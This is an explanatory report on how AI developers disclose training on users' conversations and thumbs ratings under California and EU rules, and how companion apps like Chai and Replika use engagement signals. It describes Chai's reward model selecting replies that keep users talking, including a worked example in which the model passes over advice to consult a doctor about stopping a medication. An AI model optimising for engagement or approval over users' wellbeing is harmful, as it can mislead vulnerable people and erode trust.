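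Developers must also disclose whether the datasets include personal information. The blood test would make the answer yes, but so would a web page with someone's name on it, so a yes doesn't show whether the datasets include conversations. The item on "aggregate consumer information," which Meta explains as information combined from many people that can't identify them, is no more helpful. It would cover the share of health conversations that end in a thumbs down, but not the individual ratings that a reward model learns from.

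The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, an exemption that may cover a separate safety filter trained on flagged chats. The law sets no specific penalty for noncompliance, according to Mondaq.

### What the EU template requires

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage of training, including post-training. Its section on user data has two yes/no questions, one about interactions with the model, such as prompts, and one about data from the company's other products. The company must also describe those products and tick the kinds of data involved, such as text or audio.

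None of the questions is specifically about ratings. A thumbs down is presumably an interaction with the model, so a company that trained on ratings would answer "yes" to the first question. But it would also answer "yes" if it had trained only on conversations. A "no" would be more informative, because it should rule out training on either.

A later section covers other sources, including datasets labelled by people the company commissioned and "human generated data through reinforcement learning". Ratings used as a reward signal could also belong in that section, where the company has to describe the data in its own words. But a dataset that fits several categories goes only under the most relevant one, so a company can tick "yes" under user data without ever mentioning ratings.

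| | California law | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the chatbot | Only as part of "sources or owners" | Yes/no question |
| Data from the company's other products | Only as part of "sources or owners" | Yes/no question and a description |
| Users' ratings | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Labels | Types of labels used | Description of data labelled by commissioned workers |
| Data generated by AI | Whether the developer used it | Yes/no question and the models used |
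| When the company collected the data | Period, and whether collection continues | Latest date, and whether training continues |
| Penalty | None specified | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission deliberately limited the section on user data to "minimal information" because it wanted to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". How much weight a company gives user ratings clearly falls under that description. Whether it used ratings at all is much less sensitive, and the Commission could have covered that with one more yes/no question.

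Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, but companies have another year to publish summaries for models they launched before August 2025. One of these models is GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### What the companies wrote about user data

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* consists of five short paragraphs. Anthropic's document is longer. Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* quotes and criticises it, and notes that xAI has also published one. Meta's page on its training data doesn't name the California law but covers the same twelve topics. Mondaq reports that Google published its documentation by 1 January, but Goodwin, writing two weeks later, knew of none from any company besides OpenAI and Anthropic.

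For the EU, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) is dated 8 July, six days before the model's European launch.

| | On users' conversations | Closest wording to ratings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, California | Information that users "provide or generate" | The same phrase |
| Anthropic, California | "opted-in user contributions" | Human preference data |
| Meta, training-data page | "people's interactions with AI at Meta features" | "human ratings" |
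| xAI, EU | "Yes" to both questions | "data from users and contractors" |

OpenAI's full phrase is "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". This covers a user's thumbs down, but also the blood test and a paid trainer's ranking. OpenAI doesn't mention labels, although the law has an item for them. Its 2025 post about GPT-4o, which no disclosure law required, is much more informative about ratings. OpenAI also tells users in the summary that they can opt out, but not that rating a reply can still let the company train on that conversation.

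Meta comes closest to mentioning user ratings. It trains mostly on unlabelled data, and where it uses labels, they "might show things like sentiment, topic, safety, relevance, image captions or human ratings". It doesn't say whose ratings these are. They could be rankings by paid annotators, like those Nie and colleagues used, or reactions from users, like the hearts Han and colleagues used.

Meta also writes that information from people's interactions "allows for continuous improvement of AI features". This is only slightly more specific than the promises to "improve our services" in privacy policies. But the page is about training data, so the phrase probably covers more than A/B tests.

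Anthropic's phrase "opted-in user contributions" is misleading for chats covered by the 2025 terms, because it includes data from people who pressed "Accept" without touching the pre-set switch. Goodwin, summarising both companies' documents, more accurately describes the user data as "subject to opt-out mechanisms".

In a separate notice about how it trains Claude, Anthropic lists conversations "submitted as feedback" among its sources of personal data and says it may use that data at any of the training stages it describes. One stage makes the model helpful and safe, partly with "feedback and ratings from people". The notice therefore allows Anthropic to use a rated chat at that stage. But the only raters it identifies are "human reviewers" who compare several replies to the same prompt, and it does not specify whether a user's thumbs down ever becomes part of the reward signal.

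xAI's answers are the firmest statement about conversations in any of these documents. By ticking "Yes", the company confirmed that it trained Grok 4.5 on user interactions, which is a factual claim about a particular model. In the box underneath, it retreated to the language of a privacy policy, writing that it "may use interactions with Grok" for training, subject to settings and opt-outs. The box is for describing the other products that supplied user data, but xAI doesn't name any. It mentions X only later, where it says that it doesn't train on data from X users who have opted out.

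xAI was vague elsewhere in the form too. The template requires most companies to list the top 10% of the internet domains they collected data from, by amount of content. xAI listed kinds of websites, such as "community sites", and not a single domain.

OpenAI has published EU summaries for several models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2, whose summaries are dated 29 and 30 July 2026, just before enforcement began. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, says that its statements about types and quantities of data also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". This could hide the kind of change that matters most for ratings. If OpenAI added a new reward signal in an update, as it did with GPT-4o, the model's behaviour might change noticeably while the types of data stayed the same. The Commission requires a new version when additional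 training data calls for one, but giving more weight to ratings that a company already uses adds no data.

AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* evaluates 80 EU summaries for transparency and usefulness and finds many of them vague or incomplete. The lab gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, even though it follows the template's structure. The lab also cites a Euractiv report that the EU's AI Office is investigating whether companies comply.

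### Training data in model reports

OpenAI's California summary refers readers to its system cards for more information. Anthropic's document refers readers to its system cards to find out when it collected its data, but Johnston checked the card for Claude Opus 4.7, which was Anthropic's newest public model at the time, and found no collection period.

Anthropic's earlier card for Claude 4, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists data from labelling services and paid contractors separately from data from "Claude users who have opted in". This is clearer than OpenAI's California summary, which puts both groups in one phrase. "Opted in" was accurate at the time, before the 2025 change. The quoted paragraph doesn't specify whether the users' data included their ratings.

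xAI mentions human reward signals in its model card for Grok 4.5. In the EU summary, the section meant for human data from reinforcement learning contains only a sentence about xAI and third parties creating data for "a wide variety of tasks". Together, the documents show that xAI trained on conversations and on human judgements, but it remains unclear whether any of those judgements came from users.

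Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised the training-data passages in the 2025 model cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 as far less detailed than the EU template requires. The criticism predates OpenAI's 2026 summaries, so it no longer fairly describes everything OpenAI publishes. It is still a valid criticism of the cards, because a card with one general paragraph on data can't make up for a vague summary.

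### What outside scores measure

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on a long list of questions, each worth one point or none. Two concern data from a company's own products. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic didn't earn the point for naming its main sources of usage data, because its documents didn't make clear which products were involved, but it did earn the point for how it notifies users.

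The notification point is easy to earn. In the index's example of a good answer, a company shows a pop-up in its chatbot and links to its privacy policy when people sign up for its other platform. Neither question separates conversations from ratings, so a company could get both points without disclosing that it rewards replies people like. Anthropic received its point partly for "opt-out notices", although the same report quotes its system card on users who had "opted in".

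The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, has a user-privacy indicator dating from July 2025. It is based on whether a company trains on user inputs by default and whether people can download its best model and run it privately. The second criterion is relevant because someone who asks a model on their own computer about a blood test doesn't send the developer the question or a rating.

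On the first criterion, Anthropic had a "no", while the other six companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI) had a "yes". Anthropic announced its new terms a month later, so that result is out of date. The entry was also incomplete at the time, because it mentions flagged chats but not rated ones, which Anthropic's policy already allowed it to use.

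### xAI's lawsuit against the California law

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI claims that the law takes its property without compensation and forces it to speak, in violation of the Fifth and First Amendments. It also relies on the Fourteenth, according to IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals.

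In March 2026 Judge Jesus G. Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues (PPC Land, 2026). He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but he did not make a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional. He criticized the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

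xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Outside groups filed briefs in July. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes one that defends transparency laws as a way to help people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens". CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide to the case from a policy group that supports the law, expected a decision later in 2026.

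Opponents of the suit warn in Tech Policy Press that a free-speech win for xAI on appeal would become "a roadmap" for challenging other AI transparency laws. A future law requiring companies to disclose how they use ratings would probably face the same challenge.

### The case for brevity

The companies' best argument against detailed disclosure is competition. Goodwin calls the choice and processing of training data the "secret recipe" of a model, which rivals could copy from a detailed description. Anthropic gave Stanford's researchers a similar reason for not naming its licensed sources, and added that naming them wouldn't necessarily make development more responsible.

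That argument is reasonable for a list of datasets or the weight of a reward signal, but much weaker for the fact that a company trains on ratings. OpenAI disclosed that it does so for GPT-4o, and Meta's researchers published the reward weights from their own experiment with hearts. Competitors already know the technique, so confirming its use would reveal little to them but a good deal to users.

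Neither law requires companies to publish people's conversations, and privacy is a good reason not to. Disclosing that thumbs ratings train a reward model would not identify anyone.

Meta also says it can't name a single date on which it first used its datasets because its data changes all the time. Both laws already allow for changing data. California accepts estimates and a notice that collection is ongoing, while the EU lets companies leave changing datasets out of their size estimates and update their summaries every six months. The practice of using ratings can also stay the same while new clicks arrive every day.

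Johnston accepts that companies have competitive reasons to withhold details, but argues that Anthropic's document fails both the spirit of the California law and its minimum requirements. He cites its claim of training on "billions" of tokens, when Meta trained a 2024 model on 15 trillion. He also suspects that an AI wrote the document, but this suspicion rests mainly on a detection tool and matters less than such gaps. He still thinks it may be the best of the companies' California documents.

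Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law "modest on its face". Even so, if California interpreted "types of labels" to include who supplied them, Meta would have to say whether its "human ratings" came from users, annotators or both.

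## Companion apps: terms, ratings and engagement

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or fictional character. Replika users create a virtual companion, while Chai and Character.AI offer many characters. People tell these chatbots about their loneliness, relationships and sex lives, so training on the conversations is more sensitive than training on requests for code. The apps also depend on people coming back, which gives their owners a reason to reward replies that keep users talking. Chai's owner has published a detailed account of how it rewards such replies.

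### How Chai learned to keep people talking

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) at Chai Research described experiments on the company's app, Chai, which then had millions of daily users. The team considered engagement and entertainment the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot, and explicitly aimed to get people to talk for longer and return more often.

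The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model that the team fine-tuned on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversational data had made its replies bland. To find out which replies people liked, the team could have paid annotators to rank them, but that is slow and expensive. It used three labels from the app instead:

- **Continuing the conversation.** A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it. If that number was two, the last two replies in a ten-reply conversation got a 0 and the first eight got a 1.
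- **Asking for another reply.** A reply got a 0 if the user asked the chatbot to try again, and otherwise a 1.
- **Stars.** Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. A reply got a 1 if it received at least a chosen number of stars.

The first two are implicit signals. Someone who ignored the stars still labelled every reply by staying, leaving or trying again.

The team trained a reward model, a small language model based on GPT-2, to estimate the probability that a reply was engaging. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot produced *N* candidate replies, normally four, and the app showed the one with the highest estimate:

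$$\text{reply shown} = \underset{r \in \{r_1, \dots, r_N\}}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; P(\text{engaging} \mid r, \text{conversation so far})$$

Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot late at night that they want to stop taking a medication. The reward model estimates a 60% chance that the user will write back if the reply is "Please ask your doctor first. Sleep well", and an 85% chance if it is "Tell me what's been worrying you". The app shows the second reply, which may be kind, because the user is more likely to answer it.

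This method, called best-of-*N* sampling, doesn't change the chatbot. A company that used it could truthfully say that it doesn't train its chatbot on people's behaviour, even though a reward model trained on that behaviour picks every reply they see. Chai's team saw the method as a first step and planned to use the latest conversations to fine-tune the chatbot and the reward model in turn.

### What Chai's live tests measured

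The team tested versions with and without a reward model on real users. Most tests lasted about twelve hours and measured the average number of messages a user sent per conversation. In one test, a reward model that predicted whether people would continue made conversations 51% longer, and one that predicted retries made them 21% longer.

A separate test followed new users for thirty days and also measured how many were active on the last day. All figures are relative to a version with no reward model.

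| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on whether people came back. Retries fell by about the same amount in all three versions, so the test doesn't support the explanation that people return to a chatbot because it gives fewer bad replies. The combined label may not improve retention more than the retry label alone, since each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

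Star ratings were a weaker signal than implicit ones. Users gave the full four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so the ratings did little to distinguish between replies. A reward model trained to predict ratings of at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 10%, while one trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect. Chai also had far fewer star ratings than implicit signals, which may explain part of the difference.

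The abstract claims that the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%, "which translates to" an increase in retention of more than 30%. The largest increase in conversation length in the paper's tables is 51%, and the version that raised retention by 30% lengthened conversations by only 17%. The paper also contains unfinished passages, including an "X%" where a result should be. The live tests are still valuable because they involved thousands of real users, but the abstract does not summarize their results reliably.

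An average also doesn't show whose conversations got longer. Average length could rise by 50% because everyone talked more or because a small group talked for hours. Irvine and colleagues assume that people keep talking because they find the replies captivating. That is reasonable for a detective story, but a lonely or distressed person may keep talking for other reasons. The paper did not measure whether people felt better afterwards.

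The label for continuing also penalizes replies that end a conversation. If a companion says a warm good night and the user goes to bed, the reply gets a 0. Rewarding hearts had the opposite effect at Meta, where the model said goodbye too often.

Chai had a strong incentive to use as many conversations as possible, because training the reward model on ten times as many examples added about 11 percentage points to the increase in conversation length, while making the model ten times larger added only 5. The full dataset contained 50 million partial conversations, counting each conversation once for every chatbot reply. Chai publicly released the data, which it described as anonymised, so conversations in which users had confided in a virtual friend became part of a research collection.

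### Replika's reactions and snippets

Luka, which owns Replika, says in an undated blog post that it uses ratings to fine-tune its language model. Users can give a message a thumbs up or down or label it in other ways, for instance as offensive. Luka is more direct than Anthropic and Google, which mostly describe what they may do with ratings.

The app also asks users how a conversation makes them feel, with a choice of happy, neutral or sad. According to the blog post, the company monitors the answers to improve the experience. Luka gave a fuller account to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, in a letter of May 2023. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), a decision against Luka, summarises the letter and lists three sources of data for fine-tuning:

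1. Reactions to individual messages: like, dislike, love, funny, meaningless or offensive.
2. Users' answers about how the conversation made them feel.
3. "Snippets", small parts of conversations that help the company interpret the reactions and answers.

Luka said it removed names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers from the snippets and shuffled them. It also said it didn't use personal data to develop its model. Both statements can be true only if the snippets no longer identify anyone. Shuffling helps by separating a sentence from the rest of the chat, but some sentences could identify a person even without the listed identifiers. If a user wrote "My sister found out about my drinking at her wedding", the sister would probably recognise it.

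Luka is less specific in Replika's privacy policy, as of 22 November 2026. The company says it anonymises feedback and "small portions" of messages to train its "proprietary safety algorithms" and "enhance chatbot performance". Enhancing performance could cover fine-tuning on thumbs ratings or a system that chooses between replies, as Chai's did.

Replika now uses AI models from other companies to generate replies, and Luka's contracts forbid those companies to train on its users' data. A thumbs up might therefore still train Luka's own systems but not the model that wrote the reply, and the older blog post may no longer describe what happens to ratings.

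Some of the feedback may affect only the companion of the user who gives it. Luka says that a Replika learns from its user's interactions to improve their conversations, and treats this as part of the service it has to provide. Such personalisation can work by storing a person's preferences without changing the model that everyone uses. For training on anonymised data, Luka relies on a different legal basis, "legitimate interests". Users in the UK and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) can object to this use, but the settings Luka lists cover only advertising, analytics and account deletion, so they apparently have to write to the company to do so.

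An objection may also come too late, because Luka promises to anonymise feedback "immediately" and may then be unable to find one person's contributions. Elsewhere in the policy, Luka allows itself up to a year to delete personal data it collects for anonymisation and analysis. The longer period may apply to other data, but Luka doesn't make that clear.

### Sensitive messages on Replika

Luka asks people not to tell Replika about their health, including their medications, but acknowledges that conversations with a companion may lead them to do so anyway. It promises to use any such information "solely" to generate replies and run the app's core functions. Read literally, this rules out training on a question about stopping a medication. Luka takes small portions of messages for training, so to keep the promise it would have to recognise sensitive passages first, and it doesn't explain how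 it does so.

Where the law requires explicit consent to use sensitive information, Luka considers people to have given it if they keep sharing such information after seeing the notice. This is weak evidence of consent, because someone who mentions an illness during an upsetting conversation is probably looking for comfort and may have forgotten a notice they saw months earlier.

Luka promises never to use conversations for advertising, but its assurances about human readers have become weaker. In an older review, *Replika*, the Mozilla Foundation welcomed a promise that people couldn't see users' conversations. The current policy allows human review "where necessary" to detect a risk of serious harm. That change may be sensible for a companion app, since users sometimes write during a crisis.

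The same reviewers wanted Luka to explain more clearly how much chat data it used for training. The current policy mentions training, which partly addresses their criticism.

### Italy's case against Replika

The Garante first acted in February 2023, when it restricted Luka's use of data from people in Italy, and Luka blocked the app there. In June the regulator agreed to suspend the restriction if Luka met several conditions. One was a plan to let users flag inappropriate replies and give feedback on a session, so that the chatbot wouldn't repeat such replies. The regulator wanted Luka to learn from some ratings, and users who label a sexual or threatening message as offensive probably want that too.

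In April 2025 the Garante found that Luka had broken European data protection law. As of 2 February 2023, Luka had not identified its legal grounds for using people's data, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it had no system for checking users' ages.

The first finding is the most relevant to training. The privacy policy in force on that date listed general grounds for using data but didn't connect them to particular uses, and it gave none for developing the language model. It also didn't distinguish using messages to reply to someone from using them to improve the model. Luka later submitted an assessment that cited legitimate interests as its ground for training. The document was undated, so it couldn't show that Luka had decided this before February 2023, and it didn't include the balancing test the law requires.

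The Garante criticised Luka for failing to establish a legal basis at the right time and tell users about it. It left for a separate inquiry whether legitimate interests could justify training on reactions and snippets, so the decision doesn't establish that a companion app needs consent to learn from ratings.

The fine was €5 million, according to the Garante's press release of 19 May, *AI* (2025). The release also announced the new inquiry, in which the authority asked Luka what data it used to develop and train the model, how it assessed the risks, and whether it had anonymised or pseudonymised the data. The last question tests Luka's central claim that its training data is no longer personal. An appeal against the April decision was pending at the time.

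Luka reserved Replika for adults and told the Garante that its mobile app had an age check even before February 2023. But the Garante found that sign-up required only a name, an email address and a gender, and that the chatbot didn't block people who revealed they were under 18. If children used the app, their reactions and snippets could have entered the training data along with everyone else's.

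Luka now asks for a date of birth and may require a selfie or an identity document, which it promises not to use for training. In May 2025 the Garante still considered the age checks deficient in several respects. Luka has addressed a complaint about how long it keeps data. In April 2025 its policy gave no specific period, but Luka now keeps text messages for 24 months and photos, videos and voice messages for 12 months while an account is open.

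### Character.AI's regional opt-out

Character.AI trains on chats by default but lets users in the UK and the European Economic Area opt out, according to BAA Atlas' *Does Character.AI train on your data?*, last checked against the terms on 1 June 2026. Users elsewhere, including those in the US, have no documented setting for opting out. After an opt-out, the company may still use conversations to improve the service in other ways.

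Terms.Law (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the policy that took effect on 1 July, reporting that the company may train on chats and voice recordings, with no opt-out for all users. This assessment is automated, so it adds only modest support. *Character AI Privacy Settings Guide* (Martisiute, 2026) adds that Character.AI trains on some user data after taking steps to remove personal information.

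These descriptions come from outside Character.AI, but they agree on the main point. They don't establish whether the company rewards replies for keeping people in conversation.

Terms.Law also points out a clause peculiar to this kind of app. If other people can use a character, Character.AI may keep it active after its creator deletes their account. Someone who based a character on a former partner might therefore be unable to remove it by deleting their account.

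### The FTC's questions about engagement

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies (which owns Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC can use such orders to study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave its recipients 45 days to answer questions that went well beyond what a privacy policy contains. The agency asked each company how it had trained and fine-tuned its models and on what data. It also asked about any plans or features to "materially increase the frequency or duration" of chat sessions, and about any link the company had found between engagement and revenue. These questions would require a company that used a system like Chai's to disclose it.

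The FTC also asked for minutes per session by age group, for the median user and for users at the 75th and 95th percentiles. These figures could show differences between users that Chai's averages do not. If a new reward model left the median unchanged but doubled the time at the 95th percentile, the company would have kept its heaviest users talking longer, with little effect on anyone else.

The FTC's study covers the large developers and the owner of one major companion app, but not Chai or Luka. The public may also be unable to compare companies, because the FTC reports confidential commercial information only in aggregated or anonymous form. For example, it could report that some companies, without saying which ones, reward longer conversations.

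### Openness about engagement and about data

Chai writes more openly about engagement in its paper than OpenAI has in anything it has published about ChatGPT, partly because the products differ. A companion app is entertainment, like a novel, so its developer can be comfortable wanting people to spend hours on it, but someone who asks a general assistant about a blood test mainly wants a correct answer. Meta, which offers both kinds of chatbot, was similarly open about pursuing engagement with its AI characters.

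Chai addressed its paper to researchers, though, and Luka gave its most detailed account of Replika's training to a regulator that had already restricted the app. Such openness is useful, but it does little for a user who reads only the privacy policy, and the companion apps inform that user no better than the large developers do. Luka's current wording about chatbot performance is about as vague as the usual promise to improve services, and BAA Atlas describes fewer user choices at Character.AI than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic offers.

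Smaller apps may explain even less. The Mozilla Foundation's older review of romantic chatbots, *Happy Valentine's Day! Romantic AI Chatbots Don't Have Your Privacy at Heart*, found little or no information about how the AI worked and asked whether users could opt out of training. It also noted that one app, CrushOn.AI, reserved the right to collect information about users' sexual health and prescribed medication.

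*The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), a study of romantic AI platforms' policies, calls for consent that takes account of emotional dependency and the irreversibility of training. Both are especially important when an app has no setting to turn off training. If BAA Atlas is right, an American who doesn't want Character.AI to train on future conversations has to stop chatting on the app. For someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year, that may feel like ending a relationship, and it won't undo past training.

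## Whether users can tell that their clicks shape the model

Whether users can tell that their clicks shape a chatbot depends on whether they know that companies train models on conversations, that rating a reply can override an opt-out, and that a rating may become part of a reward signal. It also depends on whether they could notice the effect in a later model's behaviour. Surveys show reasonably well whether people know about training on conversations, at least in the UK, but the evidence on ratings is mostly indirect.

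### What users know about training on conversations

Two British surveys asked chatbot users about training. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 adults chosen to match the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, and questioned those who used a chatbot at least weekly. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) questioned a smaller group, which included less frequent users, for *Hoovered up as a data point*. Both teams recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. More than 90% of participants in each survey had used ChatGPT.

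| | Grosse and Ebert | Malki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 906 people who used a chatbot at least weekly | 211 people who used one at least monthly |
| Date of survey | June and July 2024 | Not stated; published in 2025 |
| Question about training | Does the company use your inputs to build a new version that gives better responses? | Had you thought about a company training its models on a user's chats? |
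| Answers | 35.8% yes, 10.5% no, 53.8% don't know | 75.8% yes |
| Knew that they could opt out | 14.1% | 28.9% |
| Had opted out | Not asked | 7.1% |

The 40-point gap between the two figures on training probably comes mostly from differences in the questions. Grosse and Ebert asked what the company behind the participant's own chatbot does, and people could answer "I don't know". Malki and colleagues described a scenario and asked whether participants had thought about it, or something similar, before the survey, allowing only yes or no answers. By then, participants had also answered several questions about opting out and read a definition of model training, which the team added because some people in a pilot didn't know the term. The definition and earlier questions could easily have made participants feel that they were familiar with the idea before the survey.

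Other answers in the same survey support this suspicion and suggest that people can agree with a statement without having thought through what it means for them. When the researchers described a model retaining information after a company had deleted the original, 98% of participants thought it was possible. Yet a few questions earlier, more than half had expected that deleting their chats would eventually remove what the model had learned from them, and 43% expected this within days.

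The 36% is therefore the better estimate of how many regular users knew in mid-2024 that their chatbot's developer trained on what they typed. A few of the people who answered "no" may have been right, though, because two-thirds of the participants used chatbots at work, and business accounts usually exclude training by default.

Only 15 of the 211 participants in Malki and colleagues' study had opted out of training. The paper reports that three-quarters of those who knew about the option hadn't used it, but gives the count as 41 out of 61, which is two-thirds. A count of 46 would match both the three-quarters figure and the 15 who opted out.

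Many participants also misunderstood what opting out does. The researchers showed them the settings of an invented chatbot and asked what would happen if they switched off "Chat history and training". In response, 54% answered that the company would stop using their data for future training but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would also lose what it had already learned, and 10% thought the company would keep training on their data.

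About 74% of participants were not at all or only a little concerned about training, the least worrying of ten scenarios, while 63% were quite or very concerned about a cyberattack that leaked people's chats. The low concern about training is weak evidence that people understand and accept it. Malki and colleagues suspect that many pictured a company using data to improve its app in some general way, and didn't realise that a model can memorise parts of a conversation. Christakis adds that people who claim not to care about privacy still fear damage to their reputation, or a personal weakness coming to light somewhere unexpected.

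An earlier interview study, *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024) by Zhang and colleagues, found similar confusion. According to Malki and colleagues, many of its participants misunderstood how ChatGPT produces replies, for instance by assuming it works like a search engine, which made it harder for them to foresee that a model might memorise what they wrote. Malki and colleagues also report that some people in earlier interviews gave losing their chat history as a reason for not opting out. This reason still applies to Gemini but no longer to ChatGPT, because OpenAI separated the history and training controls in April 2024, according to Mireshghallah and Li.

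*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) also describes users as unsure what happens to their conversations. Awareness may have risen since these studies, particularly among Claude users, whom Anthropic asked about training in its pop-up in autumn 2025. The two surveys also don't measure what people outside the UK know.

### What users know about ratings

Neither questionnaire included a question about thumbs buttons, but both covered opting out. Participants who didn't know they could opt out couldn't have known that a rating overrides an opt-out. So at most 14% of Grosse and Ebert's participants and 29% of Malki and colleagues' could have known this, and the true shares were probably much smaller.

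People who have opted out are the most affected, and they may feel safest. In the question about the invented chatbot, 90% of participants chose one of the two answers in which the company would not use their data for future training. Malki and colleagues treat one of these as correct because it matches OpenAI's description of its setting. But that answer is incomplete, because rating a reply can still let OpenAI train on that conversation after an opt-out. A participant could have answered correctly, opted out, and then let OpenAI train on a conversation about a blood test by pressing thumbs down.

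Users need more technical knowledge to understand that a rating can act as a reward signal and so change the replies that everyone gets. The closest question in either survey is Grosse and Ebert's, about building "a new version of the CA giving better responses" (CA stands for conversational agent, or chatbot). It connects what users do with how a later model replies, but it is about the text they enter rather than their ratings. Its wording also presupposes that the new replies will be better.

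Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine might see thumbs down as a way to report a bad result. Another person might expect it to change only the next reply they get, just as "dislike" on some music apps changes only what that listener hears next. Both guesses are reasonable, because the same symbol does different things in different products.

Companies are also partly responsible for users' lack of knowledge. Before OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update in 2025, even specialists had to guess how the company used ratings, as Simon Willison's surprise showed. People who put hearts on Meta AI's replies could learn about Meta's experiment only from a research paper, so a survey asking them about it would have tested whether they could guess correctly.

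A better study could borrow Malki and colleagues' invented chatbot. Researchers could show people a reply with thumbs buttons and ask what pressing thumbs down would do. The possible answers could include changing their own next reply, sending the chat to the company, or affecting how a future model answers other people. Researchers could then show a company's notice and ask again to find out what the notice adds. The study should deliberately recruit people who have opted out, since 15 are too few to analyse separately.

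### What users see when they click

Christakis writes that at least two providers let a single click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button "silently override" an opt-out for a whole conversation. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* says more mildly that opting out is "rarely absolute". Whether "silently" is accurate depends on what users see when they click.

OpenAI gives some notice. Its help page about sharing data has a picture of a ChatGPT feedback form and describes it as including a notice that the company "may use the current chat to improve and train models". The surrounding text is about the Playground for developers, so consumers may see a different form. If their form has a similar notice, "silently" is too strong a word for the use of the chat. The word is fairer for the override of an earlier opt-out, because users would still have to work out from a notice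 about "the current chat" whether their opt-out applies.

On one help page, Anthropic shows users an example of its feedback report and explains that it stores the entire conversation. Mireshghallah and Li reproduce Anthropic's prompt as an example of "automatic" consent. That description better fits their other example, ChatGPT's request to choose between two replies, because someone who opens a feedback report has at least decided to give feedback.

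Google would need a different notice for Gemini. When Keep Activity is off, submitting feedback can send Google the last 24 hours of chats, so a notice that mentioned only the current chat would be misleading.

People who open ChatGPT's settings see more about why OpenAI trains on their content, but the wording King and colleagues quote does not mention ratings. Under the label "Improve the model for everyone", OpenAI says that training on the user's content "makes ChatGPT better for you and everyone who uses it". King and colleagues criticise the label as guilt-inducing and contrast its appeal to "everyone" with more individual wording, such as "Improve the model" or "Improve the model for you".

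The criticism is plausible, but King and colleagues didn't test whether the label changes what users choose. "For everyone" is also more accurate than "for you", since people who refused also get the newly trained model. The word "improve" in OpenAI's label is less accurate, because training on people's conversations and ratings can also make a model worse, or better in one respect and worse in another, as Meta found when it rewarded hearts. Adding "better for you" could also lead people to think that ChatGPT is learning their own preferences.

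### Whether a notice about data is enough

There is a good case for keeping the notice at the button short and limiting it to data. The user has to decide whether to send the chat, and a single sentence tells them enough to do that. Hardly anyone will look for the information elsewhere. About 24% of Malki and colleagues' participants said they had read a chatbot's privacy policy or terms, and the true share is probably lower, since the team cites another UK study in which fewer than 1% of people clicked on one. King and colleagues also think that plain explanations may be easier to notice when they are linked from the place where people act. If companies put everything they know about reward signals next to the thumbs buttons, users would learn to ignore it, as they do privacy policies.

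A company may not yet know how it will use a particular rating, so a promise that the click will change the model could be false.

But a notice about data leaves out the effect a rating could have on a future model's answers, and knowing about that effect could change how people rate. The user with the blood test may be happy for OpenAI to read the chat, and may press thumbs down because the advice to see a doctor was unwelcome, without wanting a future model to give other patients softer advice. If they knew this could happen, they might still press thumbs down, or they might decide that the advice was sound and not press it.

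The words "improve" and "train" don't make clear to users how their clicks shape the model. "Improve" suggests that every contribution makes the model better, and many people don't know what training involves. One of Malki and colleagues' participants complained that "you're not sure what you're even being asked permission for". The participant was talking about chatbot privacy in general, but the complaint also applies to thumbs buttons.

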